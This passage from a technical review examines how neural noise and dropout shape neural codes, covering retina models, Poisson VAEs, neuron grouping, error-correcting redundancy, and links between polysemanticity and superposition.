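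This difference affects how strongly neurons should fire. Suppose we multiply a neuron's activity by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, which keeps the average output the same. By the readout-error formula, the error from its noise is multiplied by c^(α − 2), so it scales as 1/c for Poisson-like noise (α = 1) and doesn't change for dropout (α = 2). If Poisson-like noise were the only consideration, neurons should therefore fire as much as they can. In a brain, spikes also use energy, which favors firing less.

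Real neurons are often noisier than a Poisson process. In one session reported in *Cortical Modulations Increase in Early Sessions with Brain-Machine Interface*, the variance of the spike count exceeded its mean in 83 per cent of 183 neurons while the animal controlled a pole by hand. A common model of the excess, which *State dependence of stimulus-induced variability tuning in macaque MT* uses, multiplies the firing rate by a random gain. If the gain has mean 1 and variance v, the count has variance

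mean + v · mean².

With v = 0.1, a neuron that averages 4 spikes has a variance of 5.6, close to the Poisson value of 4, but one that averages 100 spikes has a variance of 1,100. At high rates the second term dominates, and the noise grows with activity as it does under dropout with a rate of about 0.09.

However, neurons may share this gain. *Dopamine influences attentional rate modulation in Macaque posterior parietal cortex* attributes gain changes to factors such as arousal and attention, which probably affect many neurons together. If one random gain multiplies a whole layer, rotating the activations before or after the multiplication gives the same result. Shared gain noise therefore has no preferred axes, even though it grows with activity, so it cannot give single neurons a special role.

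### A model retina with noisy, costly neurons

The efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory neurons transmit as much information about the world as their limited resources allow. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, applied it to a model with noise at two stages. Each of 100 neurons applies a filter, a pattern of weights, to a noisy image of 16 by 16 pixels. It passes the result through its own increasing response function, which gives the firing rate, and more noise then disturbs this rate. Training adjusts the filters and the response functions to maximise

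information about the image − Σⱼ λⱼ · (average firing rate of neuron j).

The second term is the energy cost. Karklin and Simoncelli set λⱼ so that each neuron averaged one spike per image.

The shape of the response function determines which signal values a neuron represents precisely. If the output noise has standard deviation σ, it blurs the filter's signal by about σ/g where the function has slope g. A steep slope makes the signal easier to read but also raises the firing rate quickly, so the function should be steep only where the added precision justifies the extra spikes.

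With noise levels chosen to be similar to the retina's, the trained neurons resembled retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. Each filter had a centre and a surround of opposite sign. In 41 neurons a bright centre increased firing, and in the other 59 a dark centre did. The dark-centre filters were smaller and more numerous, as in the primate retina. The response functions were flat up to a threshold and then rose, much like a ReLU.

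When Karklin and Simoncelli made both kinds of noise very small, the filters became localised and oriented, like edge detectors, and the response functions became smooth. In this limit, with as many neurons as pixels, training reduces to a form of independent component analysis. These filters resemble those of neurons in the primary visual cortex, but Karklin and Simoncelli do not treat the noiseless result as a prediction for the cortex, which receives noise from every earlier stage.

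Noise also reduced the number of image dimensions that the neurons encoded. With substantial noise, even a network with as many neurons as pixels encoded only the dimensions with the most signal power, about half as many as it had neurons. A thresholded neuron covers only one side of a dimension, so the network needs a bright-centre and a dark-centre neuron to cover both. Under strong noise, filters learned with little noise transmitted about 10 bits less per image than filters learned with strong noise at the same firing rate, and needed about 50 per cent more spikes to transmit as much.

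Still, the output noise in this model is Gaussian, independent of activity and equal for all neurons, so it has no preferred axes. The neurons' special role must come from their separate response functions and the penalty on each neuron's firing. Neurons specialised even with almost no noise, although the noise changed what they specialised in.

Recordings from real retinas also suggest that the response function matters for efficient coding. Pitkow and Meister (2012), in *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells*, found that ganglion cells' spike trains were less correlated with one another than the image was. Most of this reduction came from nonlinear processing rather than from the centre-surround filters. A steep response threshold made coding by noisy spike trains more efficient.

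### Spike counts in a variational autoencoder

In the retina model, the researchers added the energy penalty by hand. Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, derived a penalty on firing from the noise itself. They replaced the Gaussian latent units of an ordinary VAE with units that output spike counts. For each image, the encoder sets a firing rate for every unit, the unit draws a count from a Poisson distribution with that rate, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the counts.

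Every unit also has a baseline rate r, which training learns and which is the same for all images. The encoder outputs a factor d for each image, and the unit's rate is rd. As in any VAE, training penalises the difference between the distribution for this image and the baseline distribution. To find the penalty, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities of a count z, which is z log d − rd + r. The average of z is rd, so the penalty is

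r · (1 − d + d log d).

For a given d, the penalty is proportional to the baseline rate r. When d is 5, the penalty is about 4.0 for raising a rate from 1 to 5 spikes, but about 0.4 for raising it from 0.1 to 0.5. The penalty for silence (d = 0) is r, so it is small for a unit with a low baseline. In an ordinary Gaussian VAE, the penalty for shifting a unit's mean does not depend on the baseline mean.

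With a linear decoder, averaging over the Poisson noise gives the full loss. Let λᵢ be the rate of unit i and φᵢ its outgoing weights:

‖x − Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖φᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ rᵢ(1 − dᵢ + dᵢ log dᵢ).

The first term is the error of the average reconstruction. The second is the readout error for α = 1 and σ = 1, and the third is the penalty on firing.

Vafaii and colleagues trained models with 512 latent units on small patches of natural images. The Gaussian VAE learned principal components, as the linear theory predicts, and about 80 per cent of its units carried no information. In the Poisson VAE, only about 2 per cent of units carried no information, and the units learned small, oriented edge filters of various positions and sizes. Sparse coding, which reconstructs images under an explicit penalty on activity, finds much the same kind of filters. But Poisson noise isn't necessary for learning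 them, since VAEs with Laplace-distributed or categorical latent units also did so, alongside many noisy filters.

They also measured how selectively each unit fired, on a scale from 0 for equal responses to all images to 1 for a response to only one image. The Gaussian VAE scored 0.37 and the Poisson VAE 0.94. But they calculated the score from random spike counts, which inflates it at low firing rates. A unit that fires at random, regardless of the image, also scores 0.94 if it averages 0.06 spikes per image. The edge filters are therefore better evidence than this score that the units specialised.

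### Separating noise, cost and non-negative firing

A Poisson unit differs from a Gaussian one in three ways: its noise grows with its activity, its firing is penalized, and its output cannot be negative. In *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, Vafaii and Yates (2026) isolated the last property by passing the samples of a Gaussian VAE through a ReLU before decoding. They compared this model with the Poisson VAE at eight latent sizes, from 64 to 2,048 units, and eight values of β, from 0.01 to 8.

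As β increased, average activity in the Poisson VAE fell by nearly a factor of 100, and the share of zeros among its outputs rose towards 100 per cent. In the rectified Gaussian VAE, average activity stayed about the same, and the share of zeros levelled off at about 50 per cent, as we would expect from units that carry no information, because half of a standard Gaussian's samples are negative. Non-negative output is therefore not enough to make firing rare, although the ReLU did raise the Gaussian VAE's selectivity score from 0.37 to 0.69 in the earlier experiments.

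If we multiply every firing rate by c and divide the decoder's weights by c, the noise term in the loss falls by a factor of c and the activity penalty rises by the same factor. The best rates balance the two terms and, for a fixed pattern of relative rates, are proportional to 1/√β. Increasing β from 0.01 to 8 should therefore reduce activity by a factor of about 28. The measured reduction was larger, probably because units also carry less information when β is high. The noise term alone favours high firing rates when the decoder's weights can shrink. Vafaii and Yates describe it as a second pressure towards low rates, which is right if the weights are fixed.

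The penalty also applies only when a unit's firing varies with the image, whereas a real neuron uses energy for every spike. Vafaii and colleagues note that the penalty is zero whenever d = 1. A unit that fires 100 spikes for every image can meet this condition by having a baseline of 100.

Penalising activity and keeping it non-negative can have a strong effect even without Poisson noise. Vafaii and Yates cite a study by Whittington and colleagues, who combined a rectified Gaussian VAE with an explicit penalty on activity and obtained disentangled units. It is therefore difficult to attribute the specialised units of these models to activity-dependent noise alone.

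### Four functions in one network

Qian and colleagues varied the noise more directly. Their network has four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons each and four outputs. Each output must equal a different randomly generated nonlinear function of its corresponding input. The inputs take independent random values between −2 and 2. The neurons are leaky ReLUs, which keep positive values and multiply negative ones by 0.1.

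The architecture does not force the network to keep the four calculations separate, so the early layers could mix the inputs and the later layers could separate them. During training, every hidden neuron received independent additive, Poisson-like or multiplicative Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The Poisson-like noise matches only the variance of spike counts, because the activations are continuous and can be negative.

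With Poisson-like and multiplicative noise, each hidden layer separated into four groups of neurons, one for each input. With additive noise or no noise, the neurons mixed the inputs. Dropout at a rate of 0.05 also produced groups.

To count the groups, Qian and colleagues compared the neurons' incoming weights. They took absolute values, scaled each neuron's list of weights to length 1 and calculated the similarity of every pair of neurons, which is 1 if they read the same inputs in the same proportions and 0 if they share no inputs. They put these similarities in a matrix S and calculated

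L = I − D⁻¹S,

where I is the identity and D is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of S. L is called a graph Laplacian, and the number of its eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups that share no inputs.

For example, suppose 32 neurons form four groups of eight, and each group reads a single input. S has four square blocks of ones, and its other entries are 0. L has four eigenvalues of 0 and 28 of 1, so the fourth and fifth eigenvalues differ by 1. If all 32 neurons read the four inputs in the same proportions, only one eigenvalue is 0. In trained networks the eigenvalues are not exactly 0 or 1, so the position of the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gives the number of groups.

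Groups of several neurons are weaker evidence of alignment than one feature per neuron would be. In the first layer, a neuron in a separate group responds to only one input, which makes it fairly easy to interpret, but several neurons share that input. These neurons may differ from one another, because a curve built from leaky ReLUs has one bend per neuron, so a complicated function requires many neurons with different thresholds.

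### Why neurons form groups

A small linear example shows how the preference for groups depends on the noise. Suppose four neurons carry two features, only one of which is active at a time, with strength 1. Without noise, the readout recovers both features exactly. The readout-error formula gives these errors, in units of σ².

| Code | Additive noise (α = 0) | Poisson-like noise (α = 1) | Multiplicative noise (α = 2) |
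|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature, two neurons unused | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two neurons per feature, none shared | 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Both features spread over all four neurons | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Additive noise favours no particular arrangement of features across neurons. Poisson-like noise favours giving each feature its own group of two neurons, because spreading a feature over spare neurons reduces the error, while sharing those neurons with another feature increases it again. With multiplicative noise, spreading also reduces the error but sharing does not change it, as with dropout in a linear layer with equally strong features.

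The linear experiments of Qian and colleagues agree with this calculation. A linear network trained with multiplicative noise to copy its four inputs did not form groups. A linear network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons did form them under Poisson-like noise, when only one input was active at a time. Averaged over such inputs, the error from the noise is proportional to

Σ over neurons of (sum of squared outgoing weights) × (sum of absolute incoming weights).

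If the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights is fixed, the sum of their absolute values is smallest when only one weight is nonzero. Using this expression as a penalty instead of adding noise also produced groups, even when all inputs were active.

The result depends on the inputs being sparse. If all inputs are active and Gaussian, the average absolute activity of a linear neuron depends only on the length of its incoming weight vector, not on which inputs it receives. Poisson-like noise then does not favour unmixed neurons either.

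With multiplicative noise, groups appeared only in nonlinear networks, probably because mixing does more harm when neurons have thresholds. In a linear network, a neuron that reads both x₁ and x₂ is useful for both outputs, because a second neuron can remove the unwanted part for each. A leaky ReLU that reads x₁ + x₂ bends where this sum crosses its threshold. The first output should not depend on x₂, so other neurons have to cancel that bend, and they add noise without contributing to the answer. Qian and colleagues similarly argue that noise in trained networks disturbs the cancellation of irrelevant inputs.

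Their linear comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the nonlinearity, because the linear network also had no biases and learned to copy its inputs instead of computing four curved functions. They conclude that the nonlinearity and the biases are probably both essential.

### A penalty in place of noise

Qian and colleagues also trained the nonlinear network without noise, instead penalizing their layer-by-layer approximation of the readout error. Groups formed for both α = 1 and α = 2, so they do not require randomness.

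Other penalties help to show what matters:

| Penalty or change (nonlinear network, no noise) | Result |
|---|---|
| Squared outgoing weights × squared activity | Four groups |
| Squared activity only | Groups, but many neurons stop responding |
| Squared weights only | No groups |
| Squared weights × squared activity, with tanh or sigmoid neurons | Less separation than with ReLU |

The plain activity penalty makes neurons stop responding because it acts on all of them, whether or not other neurons use their output. The combined penalty almost disappears for a neuron with very small outgoing weights, so the neuron can become active again. Qian and colleagues expected the flat ends of tanh and sigmoid to weaken the penalty's effect on incoming weights.

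The second row of the table raises a problem for explanations based on per-unit noise. Rotation does not change the sum of squared activities, which is the squared length of the activation vector, yet penalising this sum produced groups. The preferred axes must therefore come from the leaky ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. Noise may have contributed mainly by penalising unnecessary activity.

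The comparison of the three noises leaves this possibility open. Unlike the other two, additive Gaussian noise does not grow with activity and has no preferred axes. Either difference could explain why it produced no groups. A better control would be Gaussian noise whose variance is the same on every neuron and proportional to the squared length of the whole activation vector. This noise grows with activity but has no preferred axes. If it also produced groups, the separate noise on each neuron would not be what singled the neurons out.

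### Finding the right groups

The groups followed the structure of the task, even when it differed from the structure of the inputs. In one experiment with the combined penalty, the second and third functions were applied to two mixtures of the second and third inputs, made by rotating those inputs by 45 degrees. The first hidden layer had three groups and the later layers had four. The network mixed the two inputs immediately and kept the resulting quantities separate afterward. When the targets instead mixed the outputs of two functions, all layers before the last connection kept four groups.

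The neurons in the first layer may separate more finely than the count of three suggests, because the measure ignores signs. One mixture uses the weights (0.71, 0.71) and the other uses (−0.71, 0.71), so the measure puts neurons that read only the first mixture in the same group as neurons that read only the second.

In small networks trained with multiplicative noise, stronger noise separated the groups more clearly but made the networks less accurate. Both the gap after the fourth eigenvalue and the test loss increased with the noise strength σ, even though Qian and colleagues measured the loss with the noise off. They chose σ = 0.1 as a compromise.

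Groups also require a lot of data. With the combined penalty, the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that the first output does not depend on the second input, the network has to compare examples close enough together that the function is almost linear between them. If the range of each input contains ten such neighbourhoods, four inputs give 10,000 combinations and five give 100,000, and each combination needs several examples. A learner that was given the matching between inputs and outputs in advance would need only about as many examples as for a single function.

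The groups made networks more robust to noise. When Qian and colleagues added multiplicative noise at test time, networks trained with the combined penalty had lower error than those trained with ordinary weight decay, provided the training set was large enough for groups to appear. These were small networks on a task with a known structure, and the amount of data required makes it uncertain whether the same noise would lead networks to learn separate features in language or natural images, where the relevant features are numerous and unknown.

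### How closely dropout resembles neural noise

Dropout and neural noise both vary from neuron to neuron and grow with activity, and in both cases a silent neuron adds almost no noise. They differ in other respects, and in some of these dropout is more like what happens at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron sends signals to another.

| | Dropout | Spiking neuron | Synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
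| Variance grows with | Square of activity | Mean spike count, or faster | Number of arriving spikes |
| What fails independently | Whole neuron | No failure, but a variable count | Single connection |
| Energy cost | None | Every spike | Greater reliability |
| Present after training | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

The dropout penalty stays the same if a neuron's activity is scaled up and its outgoing weights are scaled down to match, so dropout does not push neurons to fire less. It can still favour separate groups, as in the experiments of Qian and colleagues, but it does not explain why cortical neurons fire rarely. The energy used by firing can explain that.

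Researchers usually turn dropout off after training, so the network uses all its neurons and no longer needs the spare copies that protected it during training. A brain is always noisy, so redundancy remains useful throughout life, although a brain can also reduce noise by counting spikes over a longer time.

A typical synapse releases no chemical transmitter for about half the spikes that reach it, so those signals are lost, according to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* reports that in living animals, only about 10 per cent of spikes may get through at some synapses. It also cites an argument that such failures can save energy without reducing the information a neuron transmits.

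The corresponding method for artificial networks is DropConnect. *Deep Network Regularization via Bayesian Inference of Synaptic Connectivity* (2018) describes it as a generalisation of dropout that removes random connections instead of whole neurons. For a linear readout and squared error, this changes less than we might expect. If each outgoing weight fails independently with probability p, and we divide the surviving weights by 1 − p, the average extra error is

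p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² hᵢ²,

which is exactly the dropout penalty. In a linear layer, DropConnect therefore has the same preferences among codes as dropout, including equal contributions from all neurons. The two differ in how errors combine. A dropped neuron is missing for all its targets at once, whereas failed connections affect different targets independently, so later neurons can average out more of the damage.

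DropConnect still exaggerates the noise of a busy synapse. It blocks or passes a neuron's whole activation, while a real synapse can fail separately for each spike. If 100 spikes arrive and each gets through with probability one half, the synapse transmits about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The variance is proportional to the number of spikes, which makes this noise Poisson-like. Two cortical neurons also usually connect through several contacts that fail independently, which reduces the relative noise further.

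Synaptic failures may cause the variability of spike counts. Moreno-Bote simulated networks of spiking neurons with roughly balanced excitation and inhibition. Without synaptic failures, the Fano factor fell to very low values above about 50 spikes per second. With failures, it stayed approximately constant over at least a hundredfold range of firing rates, even when the external input had no noise. Random delays and jitter in spike timing did not have this effect at high rates. The simulations show that unreliable synapses can produce this variability, but not that they are its main cause in real brains.

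Synapses may also be able to adjust their own reliability. In the model from *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, learning changes both the strength of a synapse and its probability of releasing neurotransmitter. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* trained image classifiers with noisy synapses and penalized the energy needed to make them reliable. Synapses that received higher firing rates tended to be less variable, which is consistent with earlier biological data.

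These models are more like a VAE than dropout, because training can give important connections less noise. If this has the same effect as in linear VAEs, synapses with adjustable noise could favour specialised neurons in circuits where fixed-rate noise would spread each signal across many neurons.

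## Redundant coding under dropout

A network whose neurons can fail at any moment can protect information by storing it in more than one neuron. In 1992, Judd and Munro found that networks trained with unreliable hidden neurons learned error-correcting codes. In 2012 and 2014, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues made the related argument that dropout stops a neuron from depending on particular partners, because any partner may be missing at the next training step.

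Researchers have since found signs of redundancy in networks trained with dropout, and some concluded that dropout makes neurons polysemantic. But dropout also seems to reduce the number of features a layer represents, and therefore superposition, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. Dropout can both make neurons polysemantic and reduce superposition, although the evidence that it makes them polysemantic is weaker than it first appears.

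### Protecting information from lost neurons

An error-correcting code adds extra signals to a message so that a receiver can reconstruct it when some signals are lost. The simplest such code is copying. A layer can store two numbers, a and b, in two neurons. With four neurons, it can store two copies of each number and still recover both after losing any one neuron. Three neurons give the same protection if their activations are a, b and a + b. If the second neuron is dropped, subtracting the first activation from the third recovers b.

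The third neuron in this code is polysemantic, because it responds to both numbers. In larger layers, mixing has a bigger advantage over copying. Take 100 neurons with a dropout rate of 0.2. If each feature has three neurons of its own, the layer has room for 33 features, and all 33 survive about 77 per cent of the time. Each neuron could instead carry a different random mixture of 70 features. Any 70 surviving neurons then provide 70 equations for the 70 unknown feature strengths, and at least 70 neurons survive more than 99 per cent of the time. This code stores twice as many features and loses them less often. All of its neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the layer has more neurons than features.

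However, such a code is hard to decode. The solution of the equations depends on which neurons have failed, so a linear readout cannot find it, because its weights are fixed. A dropped neuron also outputs zero, just as an inactive ReLU neuron does, so the next layer can't directly distinguish the two. Training may therefore produce copies instead of such a code.

### How much a layer can carry

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate what error correction could gain. They treat each layer as a communication channel with capacity C, the most information it can carry without dropout. Let D be the fraction of neurons dropped and N the number of dropout layers. A code without redundancy loses a fraction D of its information at the first dropout layer, the same fraction of the remainder at the next, and so on, which leaves

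C(1 − D)^N.

If the network instead repairs the damage after every dropout layer, the losses do not accumulate. The message only has to be small enough to pass through one dropout layer, so the network can carry

C(1 − D).

At a dropout rate of 0.2, the first formula gives 33 per cent of the original capacity after five layers and 11 per cent after ten. The second gives 80 per cent at any depth.

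The proof of the second formula covers a single dropout layer. Suppose the code never uses the value zero. A zero then always means that dropout has removed the neuron, so the receiver can identify the missing signals, and each neuron delivers its information a fraction 1 − D of the time. Excluding zero reduces capacity very little if activations can take many values. No code can exceed C(1 − D), because that is the capacity of a channel that marks its missing signals. Replacing each mark with a zero turns that channel into dropout, and this replacement cannot increase capacity.

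The formula is a limit on the best possible code and does not describe what training finds. With several dropout layers, the weights between them also have to correct the errors from one mask before the next is applied, which a few ReLU layers may not be able to do. To test whether a network can learn any error correction, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network with dropout to preserve part of its input. They then estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. After training, the information did not decay exponentially with depth. This is good evidence that error correction is learnable, but preserving information was the network's only task.

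### Dropout and the spread of activations

Marshall and Kirchner also looked for redundancy in networks trained on images, using the covariance matrix of each layer's activations. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. In many networks and brains, the k-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to k^α, where α is negative. If α is −1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is −2, it has a hundredth. A highly redundant code uses only a few of the available activation patterns, so its eigenvalues fall quickly.

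Marshall and Kirchner trained a variational autoencoder built on the image network ResNet-18 and varied its dropout rate. Higher rates generally gave a more negative α, though at 20 per cent it was still very close to −1, as in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. In the middle and late layers, more dropout also made the eigenvalues look more like a step, with substantial variance in some directions and then a rapid drop. A linear error-correcting code would produce a sharp step, because it leaves whole directions unused. The observed drop was more gradual, so they suspect that the learned code is partly nonlinear. Random projections of the activations also explained more of the variance in the input at higher dropout rates.

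We can't learn anything about single neurons from these results, because rotating the activations by R changes the covariance matrix Σ to RΣRᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. Suppose one feature lies on the first of two neurons and the second neuron is silent. Rotating this code by 45 degrees spreads the feature equally across both neurons. The eigenvalues stay the same, but the feature can now survive the loss of either neuron. A steep decline in the eigenvalues therefore shows that the population as a whole uses few of its dimensions, but not how many neurons carry each feature or whether any neuron is polysemantic.

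A steep decline in the eigenvalues does not require noise with preferred axes either. The linear autoencoder with tied weights gives an exact example. With two hidden units, a target with singular values 9 and 1, and no noise, the covariance matrix of the hidden activations has eigenvalues 9 and 1. By the readout-error formula, independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each hidden unit adds σ² Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² to the error. With tied weights, this equals σ² times the sum of the network's singular values. The error is therefore lowest when each of the network's singular values equals the target's minus σ²/2, or zero if that is negative. With σ² = 1, the hidden eigenvalues are 8.5 and 0.5.

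In this network, dropout at a rate of 0.1 gives exactly the same eigenvalues as the Gaussian noise, even though dropout makes each unit mix the two features, while under Gaussian noise every rotation is equally good. Marshall and Kirchner compared only different rates of dropout, so their steeper spectra could be an effect of noise in general.

### Redundancy between pairs of neurons

A measure of redundancy that concerns neurons has to treat them as separate sources of information. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, used one called partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two neurons carry about a target into redundant information, which either neuron provides alone, unique information, which only one of them provides, and synergistic information, which is available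 only from both together. If the target is a fair coin flip, worth one bit, the extreme cases look like this:

| Activations of the two neurons | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the coin flip | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| The first reports it, the second is constant | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Each is random, but they match only on heads | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the last row, each neuron is useless without its partner. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues expected dropout to discourage this kind of dependence.

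Write I(X;Y) for the mutual information between X and Y. For two neurons X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, Proca and colleagues' main measure is

redundancy = the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y),
synergy = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − the larger of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

The target was the next layer as a whole. The results are averages over all pairs of neurons in a layer, expressed as proportions of the total information.

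Their networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons and learned one of two tasks. In COPY, the output equals the first of two input bits, and the second is irrelevant. In XOR, the output depends on whether the two bits differ, so neither bit alone predicts it. They trained ten networks for each setting at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and measured them with dropout off. On both tasks, redundancy in the hidden layers increased with dropout. In COPY, networks trained with dropout also kept less information about the irrelevant input.

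Proca and colleagues then permanently removed neurons from the trained networks, starting with either the most or the least synergistic ones. After training with dropout, COPY networks worked well until more than half of their neurons were gone. XOR networks could lose more of their least synergistic neurons than they could without dropout training, but their performance still fell quickly when the most synergistic ones were removed. Dropout therefore created some spare neurons in both types of network, but XOR networks still relied on particular combinations of neurons.

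These removals are stronger evidence than the redundancy measure, which can be positive when there is no redundancy. Suppose the target consists of two independent coin flips, and each of two neurons encodes a different one. The neurons share no information, but each carries one bit about the target, so the formula gives one bit of redundancy. It compares how much information the neurons carry, regardless of whether it is the same information. Proca and colleagues checked their results with a second formula, but it also wrongly gives one bit in this example.

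The flaw matters more for XOR than for COPY. An XOR network must combine two input bits, so its neurons can easily carry different information. In COPY, only one bit is left once the network discards the irrelevant one, so any two informative neurons must carry overlapping information. Dropout also tends to even out neurons' contributions, as in the linear networks, which could raise the smaller of the two amounts of information without creating any copies.

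The networks also had plenty of room for copies, since the input contained at most two bits of information and each layer had ten neurons. In a layer with less room, copying one feature could leave no room for another.

### More copies, fewer features

Bereska and colleagues studied that trade-off by counting features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of each network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list that it learns, and each direction on the list stands for a feature. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total weight over many inputs. The number of effective features is

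F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70 per cent of the total and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 indicates superposition.

The task combined three subtasks. Each input had twelve data bits, four for each subtask, and three bits that selected a subtask. The network had to report whether the number of ones among the selected subtask's four bits was odd. Bereska and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. As the dropout rate increased, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50 per cent. The decline was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

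They had reason to expect the opposite, because they read Marshall and Kirchner as showing that dropout makes neurons polysemantic by spreading features across them. Their proposed explanation is that redundancy uses up capacity: if each feature needs several neurons to survive dropout, the layer has room for fewer features, and the network loses the less important ones. The sparse autoencoder counts a feature once, however many neurons carry it, so copies do not raise F. A neuron can still become more polysemantic by helping to protect several features, as the neuron that holds a + b does.

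Polysemanticity and superposition can therefore change in opposite directions. The earlier code, which spreads 70 features over 100 neurons, is an extreme case. If the layer held 100 features on separate neurons without dropout, switching to the protected code would make every neuron polysemantic and reduce the number of features by 30 per cent.

The effect of width fits this explanation because a wide layer can add copies without giving up features. The linear theory also predicts this effect, with twenty units keeping a weak feature that two units lose at the same dropout rate. Dropout also reduced superposition in the toy model.

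Still, the experiment leaves other explanations open. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so networks may have represented fewer features because they had learned less of the task. Comparing them with equally inaccurate networks trained without dropout, as Pona did in the toy model, would help to test this. The sparse autoencoder also used a sparsity penalty of fixed strength, and shrinking the activations reduces the squared error faster than it reduces the penalty. If dropout shrank the activations, the autoencoder would find fewer features even if the code were otherwise identical.

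Bereska and colleagues did not measure how many neurons carried each feature, so the copies are an inference. A fall in F always lowers their superposition ratio, but it means a loss of actual superposition only if F started above the number of neurons.

The claim that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic has even less direct support. Marshall and Kirchner argue for it from coding theory, but the eigenvalues they measured cannot confirm it. Neurons can also be redundant without being polysemantic. In Qian and colleagues' networks, dropout produced separate groups of neurons, in which several neurons could share one input without mixing it with others.

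### Do neurons become more alike?

If dropout creates copies of neurons, those copies should have similar weights. Zhang and Xu found that the incoming weights of their units did gather around a few directions. Mori and Mignacco (2025) seem to find the reverse in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, because in their theory dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units.

In this study, a student network learns from a teacher, a fixed network whose outputs, plus random noise, serve as the training labels. Both networks have one hidden layer with a smooth nonlinearity, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are all fixed at 1. Each training step uses a new random input vector. When the networks have very many input units, differential equations describe training exactly, and simulations with 50,000 input units matched these equations closely.

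In the simplest case, the teacher has one hidden unit with weights w* and the student has two. Mori and Mignacco split each student unit's weights into a signal part along w* and a perpendicular part that comes from chance features of the examples and starting weights. The output errors caused by the two perpendicular parts partly cancel if those parts are unrelated, and add up if they are similar.

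Without dropout, both units learn from every example and pick up much the same errors. With dropout, each unit is active with probability r, so both learn from the same example with probability r². If the weights start at zero, the squared length of each unit's weights at first grows in proportion to r, and the overlap between the two units grows in proportion to r². The correlation between the units is the overlap divided by the squared length, which is r. A dropout rate of 0.32 therefore lowers the early correlation from 1 to 0.68.

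Mori and Mignacco ran the full training at this rate. The perpendicular parts were much less correlated than without dropout. The student's units were less closely aligned with w* because each had received fewer updates, but the student made smaller errors on new inputs because the units' errors were more independent.

The cosine similarity between the two units' weights equals the product of their cosine similarities to w* plus the correlation that Mori and Mignacco measure. Dropout lowered both terms, so the units became less alike overall. The reduction was not limited to the perpendicular parts, and the signal did not cluster as it does in Zhang and Xu's networks.

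The two results can still be reconciled, because dropout affects weights in two ways. On average, it adds a penalty that favours units that make the same contribution. The random masks also give each unit a different sequence of updates, which makes the units' errors less alike. Zhang and Xu started from weights that barely changed in training without dropout, so that training did little to align the units. In Mori and Mignacco's example, the teacher has a single unit, so both student units learn the same direction even without dropout, and the effect of the separate updates is easier to see.

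This reconciliation is an inference from the two papers, but some of their results support it. Zhang and Xu also found clustering when they used the explicit penalty instead of random masks. Mori and Mignacco's theory predicts identical units when the learning rate is very small and the randomness of individual updates no longer matters. Training their student with the explicit penalty instead of masks would test the reconciliation directly. If it is right, the perpendicular parts should stay strongly correlated.

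The case of identical units also shows how neurons can become polysemantic while the number of features falls. When the teacher and student each have M hidden units and the learning rate is very small, all student units have the same weights midway through training, an equal mixture of all M teacher units. Without dropout, this state is unstable, and each student unit eventually aligns mainly with one teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco show that above a critical dropout rate, the state becomes stable and the units stay mixed.

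Every neuron is then polysemantic and a copy of every other, and the layer represents one direction instead of M. An eigenvalue analysis would give a single large eigenvalue, and a count of features would fall from M to one. There is no superposition before or after, since M features fit in M neurons.

The toy model showed the opposite dependence on the dropout rate, with features represented by single neurons at high rates. It has to reconstruct each feature separately, and most features are usually absent. In the teacher–student model, by contrast, all teacher units respond to every input, and the network only has to output their sum, which identical mixed units can approximate.

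Mixed units can work better than specialised ones when the labels are very noisy. Mori and Mignacco studied a student with two units learning from a teacher with one. Under strong label noise, they found that a dropout rate of 0.3, which kept the units unspecialised, gave lower errors than a rate of 0.04, which let them specialise. With little label noise, almost no dropout was best.

The theory partly supports the original claim about partners. Dropout makes different units' mistakes more independent, and it helps more when the student has more units. But this advantage is not always unique to dropout. Early in training, if the learning rate can also be tuned, the best choice is to tune it and use no dropout.

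### Which measures depend on the neurons

Only some of these measures can show whether dropout gives neurons a special role, because the others stay the same when the layer's activations are rotated.

| Measure | Changes under rotation? | Effect of dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | No | Steeper decline |
| Information about the input in the whole layer | No | No exponential loss with depth after training |
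| Effective features | No | Up to 50% fewer |
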